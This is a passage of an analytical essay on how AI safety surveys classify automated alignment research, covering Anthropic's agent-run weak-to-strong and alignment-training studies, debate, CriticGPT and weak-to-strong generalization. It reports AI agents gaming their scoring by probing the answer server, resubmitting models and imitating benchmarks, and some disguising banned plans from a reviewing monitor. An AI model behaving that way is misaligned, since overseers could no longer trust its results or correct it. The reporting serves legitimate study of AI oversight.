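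The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) goes to the opposite extreme and classifies each article only as AI safety research or not. Its Research Almanac, which tracks publications in many areas of AI, needed a definition that a computer could apply to a very large collection of articles. ETO defines AI safety research as research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions".

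Analysts first used the definition to label articles by hand, revising it several times. The team then wrote simple rules that used keywords, publication year and similar clues to guess whether an article was about safety. They kept the rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74% of the articles each rule picked out were about safety. They combined these rules to roughly label a large training set, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the collection.

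ETO's deliberately broad definition includes explainability, robustness to hostile inputs, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. All four disputed kinds of work can fit, but ETO counts them in one total without separating them.

ETO normally leaves out research agendas and studies of safety research itself, and it is less likely to include articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem or set questions for future work. Much of what humans have written about how to automate alignment research safely fits these descriptions. ETO might well exclude Bowkis and colleagues' paper on how automated research could go wrong, and it would almost certainly exclude OpenAI's 2022 plan.

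Articles that rely on benchmark gains to show their value are also less likely to qualify. This could exclude some work by AI agents, because people tend to give agents problems with a clear score. ETO warns readers to treat its figures as estimates and says people can reasonably disagree about the definition.

### Two research agendas: Singapore and the UK

Research agendas say what people should work on, so they don't count existing work. But surveyors often borrow their headings. (Arb Research lists the Singapore Consensus among related efforts to map the field.)

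*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other sources, with revisions from more than 100 contributors. It has no section on automated alignment research. Scalable oversight, including debate and the supervision of stronger systems by weaker ones, is in the chapter on control, under methods for highly capable systems. Red-teaming and interpretability are in an earlier chapter, as ways to verify that a system behaves as specified. The red-teaming section says that the best current methods mix automated and manual attacks, and doesn't cover them separately.

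The contributors discuss automated safety work mainly as something to watch. They note that AI companies now automate major parts of their own safety testing and oversight, which can make it harder for a company to understand how its oversight works. Their research priorities include finding out whether AI systems that oversee other AI systems can be trusted, and measuring whether automated progress on safety keeps up with automated progress on capabilities. They list the first under scalable oversight and the second under "AI ecosystem monitoring", in a chapter on society's resilience to AI failures, where few people would look for alignment research.

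*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has eleven research areas, and automated alignment research isn't one of them. The agenda belongs to the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million backed by UK AISI and other funders. Most of the areas are academic disciplines or sets of methods, such as learning theory, cognitive science, and information theory and cryptography, though interpretability and AI control are also included. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the institute organised the agenda this way to attract experts from many fields and let them go straight to the questions relevant to them.

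Scalable oversight isn't one of the eleven areas either, although UK AISI says that many of the alignment questions focus on it and on debate. It's missing because the areas are divided by discipline. A game theorist and a complexity theorist who both work on debate would be in separate areas, so someone counting scalable oversight work would have to check each discipline. UK AISI also cautions that some areas have longer descriptions because its teams and collaborators have worked on them more, not because they are more important.

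UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, one of the eleven areas, gives automated alignment research as a reason to build better tests of AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get around them. People may come to rely on AI for work such as automated alignment research, and a model good enough to do that work might also be able to cause a catastrophe. The institute also wants a benchmark for models that score research advice. Both requests would fall under the broad count because they concern whether people can trust AI to do research, but anyone filing them by heading would put them under benchmarks or control. The same area includes using reinforcement learning to train red-team attackers, a form of automated red-teaming.

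UK AISI lists "Automated alignment" in a separate description of its research interests, defining it as automating part of the search for alignment methods and part of their evaluation. The institute thinks this may be feasible for some subproblems but not others, and it invites research into which ones. Its other list omits the category, so whether a survey included it would depend on which list the surveyor used as a template.

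### The filing decisions side by side

The table shows where each survey or agenda puts the four disputed kinds of work and whether automated alignment research has its own heading. "Nearest" marks a likely place for work that the source doesn't assign explicitly.

| Survey or agenda | Scalable oversight | Weak-to-strong generalization | AI-run interpretability | Automated red-teaming | Automated alignment research |
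|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow Review, 2023 | Own subheading under "Make AI solve it" | No entry | Nearest: interpretability | Nearest: "Various red-teams" | Only as OpenAI's Superalignment |
| Shallow Review, 2024 | Own subheading under "Make AI solve it" | Under scalable oversight | Partly under scalable oversight (Transluce) | Nearest: "Various red-teams" | Named beside Superalignment, under scalable oversight |
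| Arb Research, 2025 | No heading; debate is under "Make AI solve it" | Under "Make AI solve it" | "AI explanations of AIs", under "Make AI solve it" | "Various Redteams", and partly "AI explanations of AIs" | A "See also" only |
| Delaney and colleagues, 2024 | "Enhancing human feedback" | "Enhancing human feedback" | Nearest: mechanistic interpretability | Nearest: robustness or safety evaluations | No |
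| AI Safety Research Tracker, 2026 | Own subdomain | Nearest: scalable oversight or alignment training | Nearest: interpretability | Nearest: red-teaming | No |
| Plaut, 2025 | Own topic | Under scalable oversight | Nearest: mechanistic interpretability | Under red-teaming, by name | No |
| ETO | AI safety, undivided | AI safety, undivided | AI safety, undivided | AI safety, undivided | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Under control | Nearest: scalable oversight | Nearest: interpretability, under verification | Red-teaming, under verification | No; a matter for monitoring |
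| UK AISI, Alignment Project | Spread across disciplines | No area of its own | Nearest: interpretability | Partly under benchmark design | No; a reason for control research |

Surveys vary most in where they place weak-to-strong generalization, though each placement rests on an accurate description of the work. Delaney and colleagues put it with human feedback because they group work by how a model gets its training signal. Plaut puts it with scalable oversight because people can't evaluate the outputs directly. Arb Research's reviewers put it under "Make AI solve it" because a model does the supervising.

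Surveys mostly classify red-teaming and interpretability work by the problem studied, so they group AI-run work with human work. The main exception is Arb Research's small category "AI explanations of AIs".

None of the current surveys sorts papers by who did the research, so nobody can get the narrow or middle count by adding up published categories. Someone would have to reread the papers and record what the AI systems did. Arb Research, Delaney and colleagues, and the makers of the tracker have published their lists of papers, so a recount is at least possible for those three surveys.

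## When AI agents do the research, which agenda gets the credit?

No current survey records whether people or AI agents did the research. Classifying a few studies by hand is the easiest way to see what difference recording it would make. The two clearest candidates for the label "automated alignment research" both come from Anthropic, and both also belong under another heading.

### The weak-to-strong study of April 2026

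In the project with nine Claude agents, Wen and colleagues used a small open model as the teacher and a model about eight times its size as the student. The main task is to pick which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and the student trains without seeing the right answers.

The measure of success is "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

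The ceiling is the score the student gets when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. With the same invented numbers, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a student score of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after five more days. Each agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which held the answers and returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and otherwise let it work on its own. In earlier trials, a fixed workflow had made the results worse. Anthropic says that without the starting directions, the agents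 got just under three times the human score instead of more than four times.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. They could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test data into practice data. The two researchers were also adjusting known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. And the agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They recovered some of the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, and on coding tasks they ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

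The transfer tests are better evidence. The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and hurt performance on coding.

The researchers also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did a poor job of extracting the model's own preferences, which the method depends on. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) follows Anthropic's summary in calling this the agents' best method, but Wen and colleagues' technical account lists its PGR as 0.78 and describes another method that scored 0.93. So nobody knows yet whether the best method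 would have helped the production model.

This project is scalable oversight if classified by the problem it studies, but it could also be classified by its method or by how its result was used. The method that scored 0.93 starts by searching the student's internal activity for a direction that tracks truth, which is an interpretability technique. Anthropic also used the result in an essay about AI systems building AI, as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research in general, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

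### The alignment-training study of August 2026

Chen and colleagues gave their agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards) and social bias. Each failure came with a small open model that exhibited it. The search worked like this:

1. Four "librarian" agents surveyed the published methods.
2. Five research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the failure in parallel. Each chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result.
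3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result to a shared leaderboard, and the agent started again.

This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

The scoring resembles PGR. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and what fraction of it the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scores zero, so an agent can't win by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The researchers disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

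The best methods closed between 26% of the distance (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking, where a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Petri, the automated auditing tool, then tested the trained models in conversations of up to five turns and rated them safer in almost every comparison. The audits are the tests least biased by selection, because Chen and colleagues didn't use them to choose which methods to report.

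For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

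A second monitor looked for cheating after the runs and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten the training data imitated the benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

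Unlike the April project, this one had some success with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the agent was optimizing for the same Petri score used in the final evaluation, so this trial lacks the independent check that the small models had.

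The August project counts as alignment training if classified by the problem it studies. Chen and colleagues contrast it with scalable oversight because it uses a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, to determine whether a fix works. Two studies with overlapping teams and very similar setups therefore end up in different agendas. Some surveys could even exclude the August study from the field. The AI Safety Research Tracker separates safety from both truthfulness and fairness, so it might not count a paper solely on hallucination or solely on social bias as safety research.

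### Performer, problem or both

The case for counting agents' research under the problem it studies is that the results are useful to people working on that problem, whoever found them. A researcher planning a weak-to-strong experiment, for example, needs to know about the agents' methods. Similarly, a cancer study still counts as cancer research when a robot handles the samples.

The case for crediting the performer is that the field learned more from these two studies about agents than about the problems they worked on. Weak-to-strong research gained some promising methods for small models, one of which then failed to help a large model. The lessons about agents were more general. Agents can run a long search with little guidance, they need different starting points, and they cheat in ways their supervisors don't foresee.

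We can test the two arguments by changing one feature of the April study at a time. If two people had found the method that scored 0.97, they would have written a paper on weak-to-strong generalization, and surveyors would have filed it there. The study would still have shown that agents can do alignment research if the agents had worked on a different problem with a clear score, and Chen and colleagues ran roughly this version with ten other problems. So a surveyor who drops either label leaves out something readers would want to know.

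The answer also depends on whose effort the survey counts. The people in both projects spent much of their time building workspaces, monitors and tests for the agents, which is work on automated research, while the agents worked on training methods. There is therefore good reason to credit automated alignment research when counting human effort, and the problem the agents studied when counting theirs. The division isn't perfect, because people doing weak-to-strong research by hand can also use the tests that Wen and colleagues built.

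This argument for crediting the performer gets weaker as the tools mature. Wen and colleagues have published their code. If a researcher runs it on a new dataset next year and finds a better way to supervise strong models, they will have spent almost no time on automated research itself, and "scalable oversight" alone would describe the work well enough.

Both labels seem right for the two Anthropic studies. If a surveyor applies both without splitting the credit, the agenda totals add up to more than the number of papers.

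### How much effort is 800 agent-hours?

A surveyor also has to decide how much credit to give an agenda. In a count of papers, each study counts once. But the August agents wrote a short paper for every method, with a title, an abstract and at least five references. If Anthropic had posted all 1,601 of these papers online, they would have outnumbered the links in the 2025 Shallow Review by two to one.

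Effort is even harder to count. The table shows four ways to convert the April agents' work into full-time human years, counting a year as 2,000 hours or 250 working days.

| Rule | Calculation | Human years |
|---|---|---|
| Count every agent-hour as a human hour | 800 ÷ 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Count each agent as a member of staff | 9 agents × 5 days ÷ 250 | 0.18 |
| Count the human time that the money would buy | $18,000 ÷ $150 an hour ÷ 2,000 | 0.06 |
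| Count people only | No agents | 0 |

The first two rules give different results because agents also work overnight. The third rule uses the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers in the August study, which only roughly indicates what the same time would have cost in April. At that rate, the 14 person-days that the two researchers spent on tuning would cost $16,800, assuming eight-hour days. The human and agent efforts were therefore about equal in cost, although the agents worked seven times as many hours.

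The August study allows a rough comparison of agent and human hours by results. The agents worked in teams of five and took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, or 32 agent-hours per failure. The 28 researchers had at most 224 hours between them, which is also 32 per failure. This match is a coincidence that depends on how many researchers Anthropic recruited, so it doesn't support counting an agent-hour as a human hour. The agents could also run experiments, while the researchers could only write proposals.

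One can reasonably argue that surveys should include agent-hours in some form, since a headcount misses the agents' work altogether. A survey that counts only money will also mostly miss it, because the August agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chips they trained on.

However, hours are a poor measure of what an agent contributes. An agent's hours include time waiting for a model to train. They also fall as agents improve. If a better model had reached 0.97 in 400 hours, the April project would have counted as half the effort for the same result. Extra agents also often repeat each other's work. Of the methods the August agents proposed for flattery, 98% used the same basic approach, which came from an existing paper.

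The totals would also be very large and very unstable. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time in August. If that held around the clock for a year, the first rule in the table would count them as equivalent to more than 130,000 full-time researchers and engineers. At OpenAI, the number of agent-workdays for every human workday rose from less than one in June to 3.1 in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

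Extra labour also doesn't turn into progress at a steady rate. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), the author guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to double. The author interprets Anthropic's own estimate as implying a factor of about 40, and considers that far too high. This eightfold disagreement among well-informed people is a good reason not to build a conversion rate into a survey.

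Better evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't see it. The findings also cover AI development as a whole, and alignment research may well make less progress from the same amount of agent labour, because more alignment work lacks a clear score.

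Agent-hours are therefore best treated as an input, like computing, and listed beside full-time equivalents, not added to them. A survey should also name the model used, because 800 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 and 800 hours of its successor are different amounts of research.

### When most research is done this way

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) uses internal records such as Slack messages to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026. Mint reports that the figure was less than 1% in February. The exact figures call for some caution because companies lack a standard method for such ratings and, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. But even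 a rough version of this trend would make the label "automated alignment research" problematic.

Suppose alignment research followed the same path and a surveyor tracked 100 projects. At most one would have qualified for the narrow count in February, and 26 would have qualified by August, even if nobody had changed subject. A surveyor who gave each project a single label, and put "automated" first, would report a fast-growing new agenda and a decline of about a quarter across the others. If the share later reached 90%, the label would exclude only ten projects, and a funder would learn almost nothing from it about the other 90.

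The safety share of Anthropic's computing suggests that safety research could reach this point sooner than AI research in general. In a sample week in July, safety accounted for 6% of the computing for all AI research but 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). AI therefore drove about twice as large a share of safety computing as of all research computing. If it drove 30% of the total, it drove about 60% of the safety part. Computing figures leave out a lot of human thinking, though, and Business Today reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on expertise than on machines.

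These figures also depend on how Anthropic labelled work that served safety and capability equally. It counted that work as capability, and calls its safety figures conservative for that reason. Counting any of it as safety would have raised the safety share, even though the work was the same.

A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog raised a more basic objection to measuring the share of work done by AI, which is that having AI changes what work a company does. In the August study, for example, agents tried 1,601 training methods, which no team of people would have done. Most of the agents' work was therefore additional, and a high AI share doesn't show that people were doing less.

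The part of the category that studies automated researchers themselves should last, because people will still need to know how often they cheat, whether monitors detect it, and which of their results hold up elsewhere. It could remain a separate subject, as statistics has even though every science uses it.

For everything else, a survey could record automation as a degree instead of an agenda. Epoch AI's catalogue already does this for more than sixty AI research tasks. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development, but decided against it partly because tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared under several stages. Alignment surveys that list "automated" as a subject have the same problem. They could keep the subjects and add a column for the level of automation, though the ratings would be subjective, as Epoch AI admits its own are.

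Low ratings in such a column might be the most useful. For example, OpenAI's agents still rarely do high-level planning, according to Help Net Security. An agenda where agents do little may lack a good way to score the work, and an extra human researcher could be especially hard to replace there.

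## Do scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization count?

AI agents did most of the research in Anthropic's two studies, but in most work on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, people design the methods, run experiments on AI models and write the papers. Little of this work therefore belongs in the middle count. How much of it belongs in the broad count depends on its purpose, which is harder to establish.

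### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through a game:

1. Two AI agents see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The agents train on the result, each trying to win as often as possible.

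Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether that last reply is right, rather than compare everything about the two places. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

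Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing they need. A judge limited to quick computations can settle problems in the class NP by checking one proposed answer. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a broader class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

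Real debaters and judges aren't perfect, so the claim needs testing. In a small first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels.

Debate has had mixed results with human judges. Debates of one or two turns about a story didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debate did help on the same set of questions. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers attributed the difference partly to longer debates and to judges who could question the debaters but couldn't read the story.

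Debate also has a known weakness, the "obfuscated arguments problem". A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to reduce this problem. One agent breaks the claim into parts, and the other only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first agent must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither agent can find a flaw, the estimator wins. But some correct arguments also lose under these rules, because they are too sensitive to the exact probabilities.

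### AI-written critiques

A simpler method gives the human evaluator a list of possible errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. The training went like this:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one.
2. The model wrote several critiques of the altered code.
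3. The contractors ranked the critiques, knowing which bugs were there.
4. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT trained to score well on its predictions.

An evaluator who uses CriticGPT starts with its comments and can keep, edit or delete them. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more inserted bugs than paid reviewers, even though the reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes per example. It sometimes made bugs up, but contractors working with it invented fewer and caught about as many real ones as the model did alone.

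*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had already reported that critiques of this kind barely change how long evaluators take. Evaluators edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. The critiques may have been good, or evaluators may have accepted them too readily.

### The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

Debate and critiques both try to improve the supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked instead how well a strong model can do when its supervision is poor. They used OpenAI models of very different sizes, the largest trained with roughly ten million times as much computing as the smallest. For each task, they:

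1. trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly;
2. trained a large model on the small model's labels;
3. trained the large model separately on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap recovered, the measure that Anthropic's agents later worked to raise.

| Task | Share of the gap closed by plain training | What helped |
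|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but over 40% in some cases where teacher and student were close in size | Going up in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one |
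| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training the student on the replies first, without the preferences |

The confidence reward made the biggest difference, raising the typical result on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. But no method worked on every task, and plain training did worst on preferences, the task closest to how companies align chatbots.

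The set-up may also make the problem look easier than it is. A superhuman model would probably predict very well what people will say, including their mistakes, and might learn to repeat them. To test an extreme version of this, Burns and colleagues put the teacher's answer into every question, so that copying it was trivial. The average share of the gap closed fell from about 20% to almost nothing. Even with the confidence reward, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

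Later theory points to similar limits. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main constraints are the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and a student that trains too long on weak labels picks up the teacher's errors. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) lists a paper that combines the two methods by using debate to improve weak-to-strong training. In 2026, Anthropic's agents closed almost the whole gap, though only with small models.

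### The case for counting oversight work

If alignment research were automated, people would still have to judge it. Bowkis and colleagues explain why this would be difficult. People would have to decide what an experiment on a test model shows about the real one and combine many such results into one estimate of risk, and they make systematic mistakes at both tasks. If developers train an AI researcher on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

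In most sciences, later experiments would expose those errors, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed that its safety estimate was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think AI researchers must learn to do these tasks reliably the first time, and they see two leading ways to teach them. Scalable oversight could provide a better training signal, or developers could train the AI on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, which is close to what weak-to-strong experiments study. Developers could also use oversight to check whether the skill had carried over.

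If this is right, a funder who wants automated alignment research to succeed should care about oversight work even if AI systems did none of it. A total that left it out would understate preparations for automated research. Carlsmith adds that the work could succeed, since overseers only need to judge research at the level of top human experts, not that of a superintelligence.

However, Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing methods are adequate. Suppose ten AI-written papers each suggest that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Existing debate methods combine the parts of an argument like steps in a proof, and they don't handle evidence well when it could all be wrong for the same reason. So automated research may need scalable oversight, but much of the existing work addresses an easier problem.

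### The case against

The argument above shows that oversight work is useful for automated alignment research, but that doesn't make it part of that research. Biologists depend on microscopes, but a count of biologists wouldn't include microscope makers. Humans may also keep doing oversight research for longer than other alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives scalable oversight as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

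Oversight methods have other uses. *AI Alignment* gives the high cost of frequent human evaluation as one of two reasons for developing them, and developers of any commercial chatbot face that cost. Almost all the data for CriticGPT came from OpenAI's ordinary training process. Carlsmith similarly points out that research to make AI more capable also needs good evaluation.

These other uses may still be mostly potential, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Its literature review also found nothing on how people could keep up with all the code and experiments that automated AI research produces. This gap is perhaps the best evidence against counting the whole field. If scalable oversight were mainly groundwork for automated researchers, we would expect more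 papers on overseeing their output.

The dates are another reason not to include all of this work. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, four years before OpenAI published its plan to automate alignment research. They wanted AI systems to learn complicated human goals so that the systems could help with difficult real-world tasks. A survey that classified their paper as automated alignment research would be attributing a later plan to them.

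This argument is weaker for weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues were on OpenAI's Superalignment team and published their experiments five months after OpenAI announced it. Researchers can also pursue an older agenda for a new purpose, so a debate paper from 2026 may be about automated research even though the 2018 debate paper wasn't.

The case against counting all oversight work seems stronger. Papers specifically about automated researchers could still count, but they are hard to identify.

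### Three examples

The first example, the theoretical debate paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doesn't belong in the middle count because its theorems appear to be human work. (Three of the authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.) Whether it belongs in the broad count is less clear. In the introduction, the authors say they want to provide accurate supervision for complex tasks, and their main example is an AI system that writes software. They don't mention automated alignment research there, so the paper enters the broad count only if the surveyor assumes that it was part of their purpose.

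A related paper shows that theoretical work can enter the middle count. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check an AI system's answers without assuming, as debate does, that one of two systems is honest. The checker saves a copy of the system's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking the next one, so the system can't adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones. In the largest test, the checker consulted an image classifier about 80 times, compared with 67 million for the full computation. The test was only a proof of concept, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that simple sampling would have worked about as well on this task.

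Guan and colleagues developed the theory themselves, but AI tools wrote large parts of the code, drafted sections of the paper and helped with the literature review. If writing the code is a substantial research step and AI did most of it, the paper belongs in the middle count. The same would apply to any alignment paper whose code was mostly written by AI, whether or not the paper was about oversight.

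In the language experiments by Burns and colleagues, a small model provides weak labels for ordinary language tasks. These labels are experimental material, and people did the research, so the study stays out of the middle count. It belongs in the broad count because Burns and colleagues explain in an appendix that they want to align the first model capable of automating alignment research.

Other work labeled weak-to-strong may not count as automated alignment research. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) applies weak-to-strong ideas to training language models with less data. It describes a weaker model learning from a stronger source, the reverse of the 2023 set-up. A keyword search would find both this paper and the 2023 work.

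Oversight methods built to grade AI-written alignment research are rare, so the third example is only a proposal. Bowkis and colleagues suggest "compactification", in which an AI agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent reads only those studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the first agent's score. People could then check a few studies instead of hundreds.

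This proposal belongs in the broad count, since its whole purpose is to make automated research easier to check. It doesn't belong in the middle count yet, because people came up with it and no agent has carried it out. If a team tried it and the agents' new studies contributed findings about alignment, that project would belong in the middle count too.

| Work | Middle count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
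| Debate theory (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | No | Only with an assumed purpose |
| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | Possibly, because of the code | Yes, if it is in the middle count; otherwise only with an assumed purpose |
| Weak labels on language tasks (Burns and colleagues) | No | Yes, because of the appendix |
| Compactification (Bowkis and colleagues) | Not yet | Yes |

### Can a surveyor tell what a paper is for?

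Authors often give more than one purpose for their work. Burns and colleagues write in their abstract about aligning superhuman models, and in their methods section they add that success would make it more convenient to align today's models. They name automated alignment research as the goal only in the appendix. Delaney's team and the AI Safety Research Tracker both classified papers by title and abstract, so neither classification would have taken that goal into account.

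A team's purpose can also differ from that of its paper. McAleese and colleagues present CriticGPT as a way to improve human evaluation, and they don't mention automated alignment research in their abstract or introduction. But a footnote credits OpenAI's "superalignment scalable oversight team", and OpenAI had set up Superalignment to build an automated alignment researcher. A surveyor would include the paper in the broad count only if they classified it by the team's purpose rather than the paper's own.

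Even knowing who wrote a paper may not settle its purpose. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal, the 2025 debate paper and the 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues. Only the 2026 paper presents debate as a possible way to train automated alignment researchers. Irving may have had that use in mind in 2025 without saying so, or may have thought of it later. Authors also have an incentive to mention whatever purpose funders currently favour, so a stated purpose isn't always the real one.

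Classifying work by its likely use instead would be worse. Almost any improvement in evaluation could help an automated researcher, so the broad count would include all of scalable oversight and much ordinary chatbot training.

Surveyors can still use stated purpose if they record only what the authors wrote. They could note whether automated alignment research is the main purpose, one of several, or not stated, and where in the paper the statement appears. Two readers of the same paper should usually agree. Bowkis and colleagues' paper would be recorded as "main purpose", the 2023 weak-to-strong study as "one of several, in an appendix", and the 2025 debate paper as "not stated". That last label would not rule out that the debate paper's authors had this purpose in mind.

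## Do AI-run interpretability and automated red-teaming count?

For the middle count, the difficulty with AI-run interpretability and automated red-teaming is deciding whether the AI's step was substantial. The AI may have designed and run a long series of experiments, or it may only have filled in a spreadsheet column that a research assistant would once have filled in. In either case, the surveyor doesn't have to guess at anyone's purpose.

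### Four degrees of automation

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot flatters its users. They could automate the work to different degrees:

1. **Script:** a program sends 500 fixed questions and counts how often the chatbot agrees with the user. No AI system does any of the research.
2. **One fixed step:** a language model writes the questions or grades the answers, and people decide everything else.
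3. **Choosing the next experiment:** a model reads each answer and decides what to try next, within a question that people set.
4. **A whole study:** an agent works out how to investigate flattery, runs the experiments and reports what it found.

A script isn't automated research under any of the three counts, and a study run entirely by a model belongs in the narrow count. The dispute is about models that do one fixed step or choose the next experiment, as they do in most of the work in this section.

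The 2025 essay *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes two kinds of automation. "Pipeline automation" means automating a process that people designed, and "research automation" means automating the research process itself, including coming up with ideas. The essay argues that developers could already automate many safety pipelines, but that the AI systems of the time were much less likely to be able to automate research. It also suggests that interpretability researchers already expect people to solve a hard conceptual problem and then quickly automate the repetitive part.

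### Describing neurons

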